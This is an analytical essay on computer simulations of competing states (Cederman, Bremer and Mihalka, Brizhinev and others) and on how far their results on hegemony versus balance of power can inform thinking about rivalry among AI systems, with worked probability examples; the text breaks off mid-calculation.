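# What simulations of competing states can and cannot tell us about rivalry among AI systems

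## What are simulations of competing states, and what have they found?

If several very powerful AI systems coexist, or several states armed with such systems, they may hold one another in check, or one may come to dominate the rest. Political scientists call the first outcome multipolarity, in which three or more actors have comparable power and none can dominate the others. They call the second hegemony. Writers on AI call it a unipolar outcome and call the dominant actor a singleton. Consolidation is the process by which many independent actors become few or one.

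Nobody has yet observed a contest for power among AI systems, but international relations scholars have long asked how such contests among states turn out. Since the 1960s, some have studied this question with state-system simulations, which are computer models in which simplified states arm, ally, fight and absorb one another according to fixed rules. Researchers run these models to see what pattern of power results, and whether many states survive or one absorbs the rest.

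Simulations of competing states may appeal to people thinking about AI because the two kinds of rivalry could be alike. No government stands above states to enforce a settlement between them, and rival AI systems could also find themselves without one. A state that gains a lead can often use it to gain more, which is also a common worry about AI. History offers few cases to study, because the world has had only a handful of state systems and nobody can restart one from different conditions. In a simulation, a programmer can remove one event or rule and run the artificial history again, as no historian can do with Gavrilo Princip's shooting of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914. Pepinsky (2005), in *From Agents to Outcomes*, a survey of the method, counts this ability among the main reasons to simulate. Researchers also simulate when a problem has no known mathematical solution, or when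 so many actors affect one another that nobody could trace the result by hand.

Most of the simulations below are agent-based models, in which the modeller specifies how individual actors behave and the overall pattern arises from their interaction. The modeller has to supply the actors, a space for them to occupy, and the rules they follow. The rules contain parameters, which are numbers the modeller sets before a run, such as the advantage an attacker needs to win.

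Pepinsky explains the idea with the example of an engineer who simulates air particles and a winged body, speeds up the particles, and sees the body leave the ground. The lift results from many small collisions, without being written into the program. Hegemony is supposed to emerge in a state-system simulation in the same way, without any rule that makes a state build an empire. But the engineer has better grounds for the program's rules and numbers, because we know much more about how air particles behave than about how states do.

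### One run, step by step

Much of this work descends from a model that Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka built and described in "Machiavelli in Machina" (1977). The paper's subtitle, "Or Politics Among Hexagons", plays on *Politics Among Nations*, Hans Morgenthau's textbook of realism, which explains world politics by the struggle for power among states. The hexagons are territories on a board like a war game's. Each territory starts as a separate state with a certain amount of power.

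A round begins when one state gets the chance to start a fight. In an invented example, that state, A, has 12 units of power, and its three neighbours have 7, 9 and 10. A picks the weakest as its target. Words like "picks" are shorthand for the program following a rule, in this case to compare the neighbours' power and target the one with the least.

The target has only 7 units against A's 12, so it then looks for allies, and a nearby state with 6 units joins it. The defenders now have 13 units, more than A, so A looks for an ally too and finds one with 5 units, which brings the attacking side to 17. If A's rule allows an attack at 17 against 13, there is a war. Otherwise, the round ends without one.

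How does the program settle a war? The modeller could simply let the larger side win. Many models leave room for luck instead, and a formula that is common in the study of conflict gives a side of strength X, facing a side of strength Y, this probability of winning:

X^k / (X^k + Y^k)

The exponent k sets how much a lead in strength raises the chance of winning. (This is a textbook formula, and Bremer and Mihalka's own rule may have had a different form.) A's side wins 57% of the time when k is 1, 69% when k is 3, and 87% when k is 7. The armies are the same size in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the modeller's choice of k.

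An attacker that wins then annexes territory. In Bremer and Mihalka's model, as Pepinsky describes it, the attacker conquers the neighbour, whereas in a later model by the political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman it takes only a part. Suppose A conquers its target, absorbs the target's 7 units and loses 3 in the war. The target no longer exists, and A now has 16 units. Its strongest remaining neighbour still has 10, so A's slight lead over that neighbour has become a large one. A also now borders states it could not reach before.

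The program then gives another state its turn, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times. A run stops when only one state is left, when fighting has died down for good, or when it reaches a limit the modeller set in advance.

Researchers can learn little from a single run because chance affects it at several points. They usually run the model many times with the same parameters to see whether the same pattern recurs, and then change one thing. In Pepinsky's example, states in one version of the model always attack once their advantage passes a threshold, while in another the probability of an attack rises gradually with the advantage. The two versions may well produce different patterns, and there may also be no stable pattern at all.

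### What the runs produced

In Bremer and Mihalka's simulation, played on a board of hexagons, the number of states tended to fall over the rounds, and often one state ended up controlling the whole board. This was awkward for realists because the rules came from their own maxims, and many realists hold that states pursuing power end up checking one another, which produces a balance even if nobody wants one.

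Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll took over the hexagons in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990) and used them for a larger set of experiments. They gave the states different rules of decision, so that some grabbed whatever they could while others sided against the strong to keep them from growing stronger. They also varied the conditions: how unequal the states were at the start, how accurately they judged each other's strength, what a war cost, and what the winner collected. Consolidation remained common, but some systems of many states lasted, and both the decision rules and the conditions affected which ones did. (In a separate study the two of them let states practise collective security, where members band together against any aggressor.)

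Cederman's *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997) reports the most surprising result. According to a 2001 review by the political scientist David Lazer, its simulated world begins as a 20-by-20 grid of 400 small states. Some are predators, and the rest are status quo states, which do not seek conquests. In each period, every state receives a random quantity of resources for attack and defence. A predator attacks a neighbour when its total resources exceed the neighbour's by a certain ratio, and it conquers the neighbour if its resources on that front do too. The two comparisons can differ because a large state with several borders may be strong overall but weak on any one front.

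A computer can run a simulated history thousands of times, so Cederman could change the rules for how states make decisions and how victory is determined, and see how the changes affected the probability of each outcome. Realists expect defensive alliances and defence dominance, a condition in which holding territory is easier than taking it, to keep a system of states stable. In Cederman's simulations, both made it more likely that a single empire would take over.

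The explanation is that when conquest is easy, several predators grow at once and are evenly matched by the time they meet. When conquest is hard, most predators stall at a few squares. Eventually one gets lucky, passes a critical size, and meets no other large state, because the obstacles that slowed it have also kept its potential rivals small. Lazer called the finding elegant and "fairly compelling after the fact". He also thought it counted mainly against the branch of realism associated with Kenneth Waltz, which treats the balance of power as the normal product of a world without government. Other realists, such as Robert Gilpin, had always seen world politics as a hierarchy with somebody at the top, so a model that produces hegemons challenges their view less.

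Lazer also objected that Cederman's grid has no mountains, seas or populations that do not want to join an empire, all of which limit real empires. The unifications of Germany and Italy, for instance, stopped at such limits. Cederman did try a variant in which large states extract fewer resources per unit of size than small ones, which somewhat restrains their growth, but he left geography and ethnicity out of the model.

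*Fortune Favours the Bold* (2011), a later model, gives the clearest count of how often such worlds end in one state. It was built to study overconfidence. States on a grid misjudge their own strength to different degrees, and the researchers tested which degree of misjudgement survives. They found that overconfidence survived as long as wars used up fairly few resources. To check that result, they varied the size of the grid, whether it had edges, the starting number of states (10, 50 or 100), how decisive conflict was, and how widely confidence varied at the start. They ran each of the 162 combinations of settings 50 times, for a total of 8,100 runs. A run ended when one state was left or when 50 time steps had passed without any fighting. In most cases, only one state remained.

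This is substantial evidence that consolidation in that model did not depend on a single setting. Most runs ended in consolidation, but the researchers had chosen the settings to test something else. A different set of settings would have given a different share, so the share does not estimate how often real rivalries end this way.

*Modelling Hegemonic Power Transition in Cyberspace* (Brizhinev, Ryan and Bradbury, 2018) presents an agent-based model in which states have no territory to conquer. They meet in pairs and either cooperate, in which case both grow richer, or fight, in which case each tries to take wealth from the other. A mathematical function converts a state's wealth into its probability of winning. Researchers can vary this function, whose shape represents the environment in which the states compete, according to the model's published code (Brizhinev, *Cyberworld 1*, 2018).

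Hegemons appeared here too, but how secure they were depended on how hard it was to gain more power as wealth increased and how much the states cooperated. If each additional unit of wealth adds less power than the one before, a very rich state has only a small edge over a moderately rich one. The researchers argued that cyberspace is a domain of this sort, with power widely spread and cooperation relatively easy, and that it therefore suits hegemony less well than land or sea. They also found that states varied continuously in power and length of life, with hegemons at the high end rather than forming a separate class.

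*Modelling the Trump effect*, a commentary on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, The Strategist, describes two sets of results in more detail, with the model tuned for the physical domains instead of cyberspace. Each simulated world starts with 20 equal states and settles after about 1,000 time steps. Its general behaviour then stays the same, even beyond 100,000 steps. With little cooperation, one very wealthy hegemon lasts a long time. A few middle powers occasionally challenge it, usually without success, and their combined wealth is less than the hegemon's. With more cooperation, there are more middle powers and every state is richer, including the hegemon while it lasts, but its dominance is shorter. Challengers bring it down and replace it, and the structure beneath them stays much the same.

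| Model | Main rule | Usual outcome | What changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bremer and Mihalka (1977) | States attack weak neighbours, both sides seek allies, and a victorious attacker annexes | Consolidation, often down to one state | Starting strengths and luck in war |
| Cusack and Stoll (1990) | The same kind of board, with several rules of decision | Consolidation common, though some systems of many states last | The states' decision rules; the costs and rewards of war |
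| Cederman, *Emergent Actors* | Predators attack when stronger overall and conquer when stronger locally | One empire or several powers, depending on the settings | Defensive alliances and easier defence made one empire more likely |
| Brizhinev and colleagues | Pairs of states cooperate or fight over wealth | A hegemon among surviving weaker states | More cooperation, and power that is harder to buy with wealth, weakened hegemony |

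### Where the models disagree

Hegemony is the usual outcome in the table, but the term covers two different situations. On the grids, a conquered state disappears and its territory passes to the conqueror, so a run can end with only one state. In the cyberspace model, a hegemon is far more powerful than the other states, but they still exist and some may later replace it. This difference matters greatly for AI. A singleton that has eliminated or absorbed every rival leaves nobody to correct its mistakes, whereas a leading system that others can overtake is closer to the world's experience with great powers.

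The models also give opposite results on whether cooperation protects a system of states from domination by one of them. In Cederman's model, defensive alliances helped make an empire possible, while in the model by Brizhinev and colleagues, cooperation shortened the reign of hegemons. Both findings can be true because they concern different kinds of cooperation. Cederman's alliances protect small states without making them larger, whereas cooperation in the other model makes both partners richer and so produces the middle powers from which challengers come. Anyone who wants to argue that cooperation among AI developers would prevent one of them from dominating would therefore have to specify the kind of cooperation, since a pact to defend one another and an agreement to share technology might have opposite effects.

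In *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State*, Levine and Modica (2011) used equations instead of simulated agents to study societies that compete by conflict, with an advantage for the more powerful. They derived a tendency to hegemony on the further condition that outsiders have little influence. In a simple example, the resulting hegemons taxed too heavily and left their people worse off than necessary. The grid models have no outsiders. Every actor that could affect the result is on the board from the start and can be conquered, so these models cannot be used to study what an outside power would do.

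Cederman's simulation also has many more contestants than the realists he was criticising had in mind. Its 400 proto-states are meant to show how a world of states comes about, whereas the realists were thinking of the few great powers of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Lazer suggested selecting the runs in which a small number of great powers emerged, and checking whether alliances and strong defences still had their perverse effect from that point on. This experiment would also be more useful for AI, where people worry about a contest among a few leading developers or governments. The argument about timing depends on predators still being small when the obstacles slow them down. If the rivals are already large, strong defences might preserve the existing balance among them, as realists have always said.

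### Forecast, mechanism and existence proof

When most runs of a model end with a single state, someone concerned with AI can use that result in several ways, some of which need much more evidence than others.

The most ambitious way to use such a result is as a forecast that a rivalry among AI systems will probably end in hegemony because most simulated rivalries did. For the forecast to work, the rules would have to resemble the real contest, and the modeller would have to try parameter values in proportion to how plausible they are. None of the models above was built to meet the second condition. A step in the cyberspace model also does not correspond to a year or any other period, so a "long-lived" hegemon is long-lived only compared with the other states in the same program.

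The commentary in The Strategist shows how readily people start using such models to forecast. It states that the models reveal general classes of behaviour and do not claim to show precise behaviour. It then identifies the hegemon with the United States and the low-cooperation world with Donald Trump's "America First" policy, and concludes that the policy would leave all nations poorer while prolonging American dominance. That may be right, but only the commentators link the model to particular countries. Its 20 states begin as equals and differ only in what happens to them afterwards.

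Some events may also be unpredictable however good the data are. Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, compared a system of states to a pile of sand onto which grains fall one at a time. Most grains set off a small slide or none, but a few set off a very large one, depending on exactly where and when they land. Cederman wrote that predictions of particular events in such systems are often futile, although the overall distribution of large and small events can be quite regular. A forecaster might therefore hope to say something about how often rivalries end in hegemony without being able to predict whether a particular rivalry will.

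A more modest use of the model is to identify a mechanism. In the same paper by Cederman, for example, conquest strengthens the conqueror and weakens the loser, which changes the calculations of everyone nearby and opens up new opportunities for conquest, so one victory can set off a chain of others. This mechanism could operate among AI developers if one that defeats a competitor also acquires what made the competitor strong, such as its chips, staff or customers. If victory brings nothing that helps in the next contest, the frequency of empires on a grid is irrelevant, however high it was. Even where the mechanism does operate, something else may stop it, and Cederman himself wrote that deterrence and the limits of infrastructure can end a chain of conquests.

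An existence proof requires even less, because it shows only that an outcome can arise from stated assumptions, not how likely it is. Cederman openly took this approach in 2001, in a paper that aimed to reproduce a known pattern in the sizes of wars "at all" and left a thorough test of robustness for later. The models in Cederman's earlier book, which its description calls "computerized thought-experiments", can serve the same purpose. Suppose someone argues that AI will favour the defender, for example because good systems will find and repair weaknesses faster than others can exploit them, and that a balance of power must therefore follow. Cederman's grid is a counterexample, since strong defences there made a single empire more likely, but it does not rule out the weaker claim that a balance will usually follow. Simulations can also provide counterexamples to the claim that an actor who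 once gets ahead of everyone else will necessarily stay there. In the high-cooperation world of Brizhinev and colleagues, one hegemon after another falls to a challenger.

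## How far do the rules and parameters decide the result?

Simulated worlds often end with one state, but in many of them the rules guarantee that ending. If states can absorb one another but never split, their number can never rise. As long as there is always at least a small chance of another absorption, the number will eventually fall to one.

Suppose that whenever two or more states remain, the chance that one absorbs another in the next round is at least 1 in 1,000. The chance that 10,000 rounds pass without an absorption is then at most 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000, and it shrinks towards zero as the run continues. A world of 400 states takes longer because it needs 399 absorptions, but it also ends up with one state. Several states can survive for good only if fighting stops, or becomes rare so quickly that the remaining chances of an absorption add up to very little.

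A researcher who builds such a world therefore learns nothing about states from finding one survivor. A run that ends with several survivors is more informative, because something must have stopped the fighting and the researcher can look for the cause.

In some models, including Cederman's, a state breaks up when an enemy takes its capital, so the number of states can rise for a while. This delays the final outcome but does not change it, because once one state has absorbed every rival, no enemy is left to take its capital. That state can lose its position only if the modeller lets it split from within, as the Soviet Union did in 1991. Cederman left that possibility out of the 2001 model of war sizes.

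### When states can also split

An invented example shows how much depends on splitting. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real states.

Suppose k states stand in a row and each can fight only the states next to it. The row has k − 1 borders. At each border, one neighbour absorbs the other at rate c, so a border lasts 1/c on average before an absorption removes it. Each state also splits in two at rate s. In the whole row, absorptions therefore occur at rate c(k − 1) and splits at rate sk.

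Let P(k) be the share of time, over a very long period, in which there are exactly k states. The world has to move from k states up to k + 1 about as often as it moves back down, since it cannot make the same upward move twice without coming down in between. Upward moves happen at rate P(k) × sk. Downward moves happen at rate P(k + 1) × ck, because k + 1 states have k borders. Setting the two equal gives:

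P(k + 1) = (s/c) × P(k)

Two states are thus s/c times as common as one, three are s/c times as common as two, and so on. The shares must add up to 1, and when s is smaller than c this gives a simple result:

P(1) = 1 − s/c

If states split a tenth as fast as borders disappear, one state rules the whole row 90% of the time. This falls to 50% if they split half as fast, and to 10% if they split nine tenths as fast. The rules are the same in all three cases and only the ratio of the two rates changes, so a modeller who didn't know that ratio could report either that hegemony is normal or that it is rare.

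Now suppose that any state can fight any other, as if distance did not matter, and leave everything else alone. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs among k states, so absorptions occur at rate c × k(k − 1)/2. With two states there is still only one pair, and nothing has changed. With ten states there are 45 pairs where there used to be 9 borders, so crowded worlds thin out much faster. The same balancing of upward and downward moves, with λ standing for 2s/c, gives:

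P(k + 1) = λ/(k + 1) × P(k), and so P(1) = λ/(e^λ − 1)

The share of time under one state is now about 90%, 58% and 36% for the same three ratios.

The splitting rule is just as open to choice. In the row, a tiny state splits as readily as an empire. Suppose instead that a state splits at a rate proportional to its share of the territory, so an empire holding everything splits at rate s and a state holding a tenth splits at rate s/10. If only neighbours fight, the share of time that one state holds all the territory becomes e^(−s/c).

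| s/c | Only neighbours fight | Every pair can fight | Only neighbours fight, and large states split more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 58% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 36% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 0%, as the number of states grows without limit | 16% | 22% |

All three versions give the same answer when splitting is rare, but the choice between them matters a lot when splitting is common. At a ratio of 0.9, one state rules four times as often in the last column as in the first, even though the parameter values are identical.

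One-state rule is also temporary in all of these worlds, lasting 1/s on average before the state splits. If 1/c is 50 years, the average is 500 years when s/c is 0.1 and about 56 years when s/c is 0.9.

### How long is a step?

The percentages in the table depend only on the ratio of s to c, so they are the same whether borders last for decades or for days. Anyone making a forecast also needs to know how long the process takes.

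In the earlier row where only neighbours fight, five states that cannot split have four borders, so the average wait for the first absorption is 1/(4c). The next three waits average 1/(3c), 1/(2c) and 1/c, for a total of about 2.08/c until one state remains. Nearly half of this is the last stage, when only two states are left. The whole process takes about a century on average if 1/c is 50 years, and about a year if 1/c is six months. A century leaves time for new competitors to appear and for governments to change the law several times, but a year may be too short for either.

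The length of the run matters for the same reason. In this five-state row, the chance that one state has taken over by time t is (1 − e^(−ct))^4. If 1/c is 50 years, the chance is 16% after 50 years, 56% after 100 and 97% after 250. Three researchers could run the same program for these three periods and report that hegemony is unusual, about as likely as not, and almost inevitable, respectively.

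Modellers seldom say how long a step lasts. One of Cederman's runs from 2001 began with 900 states and had 66 left at step 500 and six at step 10,000. That run would cover 27 years if a step were a day, or about twice the time states have existed if a step were a year. The paper gives no reason to prefer either reading. Bennett's model of Old World states, in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (2022), is an exception, with two-year steps and runs that cover 3,000 years from 1500 BCE, though Bennett tuned some of its constants to the historical record.

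*Fortune Favours the Bold*, the study of overconfidence, treats frequent war as a harmless simplification, arguing that more peace between wars would only slow the model down. That is reasonable if the question is which kind of state wins in the end rather than how quickly it wins.

Speeding up some processes more than others can also change the outcome. Suppose s/c is 0.9 in the row where only neighbours fight, and a new technology makes absorption ten times faster without affecting splitting. The ratio drops to 0.09, and the share of time under one state rises from 10% to 91%. If the technology makes both ten times faster, the share stays at 10% and everything happens sooner. We can't tell which effect a real technology would have from a model whose steps have no fixed length.

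### What a parameter sweep tests

Modellers usually deal with uncertain inputs through sensitivity analysis, changing the inputs and recording how much the output changes. A parameter sweep does this systematically by running the model at many combinations of values. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, by Dominic Johnson, Nils Weidmann and Cederman, reports a careful sweep of 8,100 runs, but these runs tested some of the model's results much better than others.

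In its standard form, the model has 50 states on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces. At each step, a state collects one unit of resources from every province it holds. It then estimates its chance of beating each neighbour and attacks the one with the highest estimate, provided that estimate is above a threshold, normally 50%. The estimate uses the state's own strength multiplied by a confidence factor, so a factor of 2 doubles its apparent strength and a factor below 1 reduces it. The fighting itself uses only real strength, and a state fighting several wars must divide its resources among them. The winner of a war takes one province from the loser.

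The simulations tested whether overconfident states would come out ahead. In all 162 combinations of settings, the median confidence factor at the end was above 1, though it ranged from 1.05 to 3.09. The sweep therefore strongly supports the claim that overconfidence wins in this model, but gives much less support to any claim about how much overconfidence is best.

Most of these runs ended with one state, but the sweep did not vary the settings that probably mattered most for that result. The attack threshold stayed at 50%, and the only loss from war was the territory the loser gave up, so it is hard for two neighbours to stay at peace. The stronger of the two has a better than even chance of winning, so it will attack a neighbour unless it underrates itself so badly that it thinks it is weaker. States that underrate themselves tend to die out, so the survivors are always ready to fight.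 Since a run could otherwise end only after 50 steps of peace, it isn't surprising that most ended with a single survivor.

The researchers increased the losses from war in a separate set of runs, but did not use those runs to study how many states survived.

A sweep also changes only the values and leaves the rules fixed. In this model, states cannot form defensive alliances, and no part of a state can secede. *Fortune Favours the Bold* acknowledges these limits and notes that defensive alliances could protect weak states. Attackers gang up on weak states without any rule for doing so, because several neighbours often pick the same easy target at the same time. Defenders would need some way to make and keep commitments, which the modeller would have to add. Trying more grid sizes cannot show what would happen if states had that ability. Similarly, trying every value of s/c in the row of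 neighbours would not show what happens when every pair can fight.

Modellers have also tuned their rules against hegemony. For the 2001 study, published in its final form as *Modeling the Size of Wars* (2003), Cederman needed a world with many states, because a world with few of them has too few wars to measure. Getting one required "precise tuning", and Cederman said that the calibration had been difficult. He set the advantage a state needed before attacking at a ratio of 2.2, which left about the right number of states. A much higher ratio would have reduced the number of states, because it reduced competition. He also made the income from distant provinces fall off steeply so that large states would not grow too easily. The many-state world therefore depended on the modeller's choices, as the single survivors did elsewhere.

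Some assumptions are never varied in a parameter sweep because nobody recognizes them as assumptions. Lazer found one in Cederman's earlier model, where each square produces its own random amount of resources and a state's income is the sum over its squares. Good and bad luck then largely cancel out in a large state. If the squares vary independently and to the same degree, a 100-square state's income fluctuates only a tenth as much, relative to its size, as a one-square state's. A standoff between two large predators is therefore much more stable than one between two small predators with the same ratio of strength. This may or may not be true of real states, but in the model it results from the choice to draw income randomly for each square and add it up.

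Lazer also recalled a summer school at the Santa Fe Institute where Christopher Langton, a founder of the field of artificial life, arranged students in a 10-by-10 grid. Each student was to act as a cell in Conway's Game of Life, a program in which simple rules about neighbouring cells produce elaborate moving patterns. Langton wanted to film the patterns, but they depended on every cell following its rule, and someone was always making a mistake. He gave up after almost an hour. States are unlikely to follow rules more reliably than the students did, so a result that requires perfect rule-following would be of little use for predicting their behaviour.

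### Pepinsky's objections

Pepinsky argued in 2005 that simulations of world politics had a more basic problem than untested numbers, which was that scholars do not agree on what the numbers should be. Nobody can look up how much stronger a state must be before it attacks, so the modeller has to choose something. (People who model competition among AI developers have the same difficulty, with even less history to go on.)

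Pepinsky worried about how modellers adjust their simulations. A modeller who gets a world without wars, which is obviously wrong, may change some parameters or the kinds of actors and try again until the output looks like the real world. It is then almost impossible to tell whether the model explains anything, because the modeller would have kept changing it until it matched. Researchers also have no accepted standard for how sensitive a result can be to its parameters before they should stop trusting it.

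Pepinsky also objected to the rules. The simulations in the survey had only states as actors, but many scholars think that companies, ethnic groups, social movements and individual leaders affect world politics, or that governments act as they do because of bargaining at home. Adding such actors would bring in new causes of war and peace as well as more detail. For example, if democracies rarely fight one another, a model needs to include each state's type of government.

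The usual map was also criticised. It was a flat grid with edges, which the real world does not have, and researchers had not checked whether this affected the results. States on the grid could fight only their neighbours. Cederman had acknowledged research that found wars against an ally's enemy are more common than wars between neighbours, but kept the neighbours-only rule.

Some of these objections are more serious than others. The one about edges was easy to test, and in *Fortune Favours the Bold* overconfidence won whether the map had edges or wrapped around. The restriction to neighbours matters more, as the invented example suggests, since letting every pair of states fight raised the share of time under one state from 10% to 36% in one case. The objection about actors is the hardest to answer, because if a model contains only states, changing its parameters cannot show what companies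 or voters would do.

Pepinsky wanted researchers to keep using simulation. In the survey, he asked them to try rules from rival theories and to show that including what they had left out would not have changed the result. Both requests are fair, but a modeller might never finish the second, because there is no end to the things a model leaves out.

### What modellers can say in reply

Cederman defended simulation as an aid to reasoning. It can reveal a mistake in an argument that sounded convincing, and it can help identify the conditions under which a claim about states holds. But Cederman called the problem of parameters "the most serious threat" to this kind of research. Pepinsky accepted that simulations can aid reasoning but warned against "confusing analogy with analysis", because a model built on false assumptions can still produce output that looks right.

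The defence is good enough for an existence proof, which does not require the simulated world to be typical, but it does not help someone who wants to know how often rivalries end in hegemony.

The political scientists Scott de Marchi and Scott Page have recommended exploring "neighborhoods of models". The modeller builds several models that differ in a rule or an assumption and looks for results they have in common. Unlike a parameter sweep, this can test changes to the rules as well. The table of splitting and absorbing worlds is a very small neighbourhood. In all of its versions, one state usually rules when splitting is rare, so that conclusion does not depend on who can fight whom. The results differ when splitting is common, so a careful modeller would not claim to know what happens then.

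But researchers still have to decide which models belong in the neighbourhood. If all of the models have only states as actors, their agreement does not answer Pepinsky's objection. The models in a neighbourhood may also, between them, produce every possible result. De Marchi (2022), in *The complexity of polarization*, made a similar complaint about a model of political opinion by Robert Axelrod and colleagues. A modeller can make the population end up polarised or gathered in the centre by choosing three values: how tolerant people are, how much they meet others with different views, and how strongly they respond. A model that can produce any outcome is hard to prove wrong. Exploring it more thoroughly would usefully show which values lead to which outcomes, but researchers would have to measure the real values before they could predict anything.

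Another check is for someone else to write the program again, which can expose programming errors and decisions that the original modeller didn't mention. *Meta-Analysis of Social Models*, a 2019 paper by the Hamburg computer scientists Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer, reports such an attempt. Cederman gave them a printout of almost all the code for the 1997 model. Störmer worked out what the old Pascal program did and wrote a new version in Python.

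The new version has 13 adjustable parameters. Testing every combination of three values for each would take about 1.6 million settings, so the two researchers drew 110 settings at random from ranges they thought reasonable and ran each ten times. Simulations with more fighting tended to end with fewer states. But in about 75% of the simulations, the number of states stayed the same or fell only slightly. The researchers wrote that the rise of empires would be quite unlikely if all settings were equally likely.

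Under the rules of one of the best-known models in the field, three quarters of worlds did not consolidate, whereas studies in which a single state usually wins give the opposite impression. The choice of numbers can therefore decide whether empires appear at all. But the 75% figure is not a general rule, because it depends on the ranges from which the researchers drew those numbers, and some of the draws were strange. In one published setting, a battle uses up 172 units of each side's resources, while the average harvest is 5 units per round. A state would need more than 30 rounds to recover what it lost in one battle, which would probably make empires slow to form. Each run also lasted a fixed number of rounds, so some worlds that seemed stable may have been consolidating too slowly to notice before the run stopped.

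Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer rewrote Cederman's program but kept its rules, so their work did not test those rules. They suggested that a fuller study would vary the rules too. They also noticed that very different settings sometimes produced almost the same amount of fighting and number of surviving states. A modeller therefore could not work out the right settings for a real rivalry just from knowing exactly how it turned out.

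## Does reproducing the historical record show that a model is right?

Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer found that very different settings of one program could lead to much the same ending. Programs with different rules can also end alike, which is a problem for anyone who judges a model by how well it reproduces history. Modellers who do so start from stylized facts, broad regularities in the historical record, and check whether the model's output shows them too. They often also calibrate the model, choosing parameter values that bring its output close to known data.

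### Which facts should a model match?

Historians know roughly what territory each large empire held in each century. Their maps show that around 600 BCE, the largest states of Africa, Europe and Asia quadrupled in area within 200 years. Small states left fewer traces, so researchers usually count only states above a minimum size, which was 100,000 square kilometres in one of the studies of empires below and 200,000 in another.

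The sizes of wars also follow a regular pattern. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted violent conflicts between 1820 and 1945 by the number of deaths, using categories that each stood for ten times as many deaths as the one before. There were 188 conflicts with roughly a thousand deaths, then 63, 24 and 5 in the next three categories, and only the two world wars in the highest. Cederman, in *From Billiard Balls to Sandpiles*, a draft of the 2003 study of war sizes, looked at wars between states from 1820 to 1997. Their sizes came close to a power law, in which the probability that a war S is larger than some size s is:

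P(S > s) = C × s^D

Here C is a constant. Cederman estimated D at −0.41, so wars above a given size become 2.6 times rarer each time that size increases tenfold. For wars among European great powers from 1495 to 1965, D was −0.57, so they become 3.7 times rarer with each tenfold increase.

A power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and straight lines fitted both sets of wars with an R² of about 0.99. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that the line accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.) This is weaker evidence for a power law than it looks, because a plot of the probability of larger wars can only slope downwards, and a straight line often fits such a plot well even when the sizes follow some other curve. Small wars are clearly common and enormous ones very rare, but the exact curve is less certain because many death tolls are guesses and researchers have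 to decide which fighting belongs to the same war.

How often a balance of power lasts and how often it gives way to hegemony matter most for this subject, but they are much harder to measure. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) collected eight case studies from outside modern Europe, including the Assyrian empire, the Greek city-states, ancient India, the rise of Rome and the warring states of ancient China. The studies tested whether states usually balance against a potential hegemon, and whether balances are therefore the most common condition of international systems. Kaufman and colleagues concluded that the cases contradicted much of the conventional wisdom. The project's results also appeared in an article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (2007).

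The book includes a count of the decades that international systems spent under different distributions of power. Such a count depends heavily on definitions. In 1953, the political scientist Ernst Haas found eight meanings of "balance of power", and in 2002 the United States government used the phrase for a situation in which it was dominant. It is also unclear where hegemony begins. Imperial China was far stronger than Korea or Vietnam for centuries, but both mostly governed themselves, so one researcher might code the region as a hegemony and another as a system of independent states. Counting by decade also means that a single hegemony lasting 300 years is counted 30 times.

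Another stylized fact is the contrast between China, which repeatedly reunited under one government, and Europe, which stayed divided after the fall of Rome. The contrast is well established, but we don't know for certain what caused it. *Spread of the cycles*, a paper on feedbacks in human history, attributes it to geography: northern China has a large core of productive farmland, while mountains and other barriers divide Europe's farmland. That explanation is plausible, but China and Europe differ in many other ways, and comparing two regions cannot show which difference was responsible.

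The data themselves can also be wrong. In *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) review the field that tests mathematical models of history, much of which relies on a shared databank called Seshat. They describe a 2019 study in *Nature* that used Seshat to argue that complex societies came before moralizing gods. Most of the relevant data were missing, and the researchers had treated the gaps as evidence that such gods were absent. When critics used only the observed data, the result reversed, and *Nature* retracted the study in 2021. A model calibrated to the original data would have reproduced the researchers' assumption about the missing data.

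### Two explanations of one map

Researchers have tested models of the empires of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE more thoroughly than any other models of this kind. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) presents the best known of them. It divides the land into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres, and each square that could support farming begins as a separate polity, meaning any political unit from a village to an empire.

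Each square can have "ultrasocial traits", institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate. These take resources to maintain and tend to disappear. Polities attack their neighbours at random, and larger polities with more of these traits are more likely to win. The winner takes a square and may impose its traits there, which becomes more likely as military technology improves. That technology starts near the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where nomads developed fighting on horseback, and spreads outwards. Intense warfare thus spreads the traits that hold large states together. A polity can also break up, especially if it is large or has few of the traits.

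To score the model, the researchers compared each square's simulated and historical "imperial density", the share of a period that the square spent inside a large and lasting polity. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in historical density, but only 16% when they removed the effect of spreading military technology.

This drop doesn't show that the steppe is essential, because a model that James Bennett published in 2016 accounted for 60% of the variation without any nomads and with a different mechanism, as Bennett recalls in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*. In that model, a state's farmers support a class of warriors, who conquer land for as long as they can. The number of warriors keeps growing after expansion stops, until there are too many for the available wealth and the state splits in a civil war. The new states have different centres, so they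 can reach land that the old one couldn't, and large states spread across the map. In 700 BCE, the model doubles the military efficiency of every state, regardless of location.

This is an example of equifinality, where different mechanisms produce the same observed pattern, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the mechanism. Removing the spread of technology from Turchin's program showed that the program needed it to reproduce the historical record. But another program reached nearly the same score without it, so the test doesn't show that the spread of technology was necessary in history.

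The two scores could hide different errors, however. Suppose both come from ordinary regressions on the same squares. The two simulated maps then have correlations with the historical one of r₁ = √0.65 and r₂ = √0.60, or about 0.81 and 0.77. The correlation between the simulated maps must lie in this range:

r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) ≈ 0.62 ± 0.37

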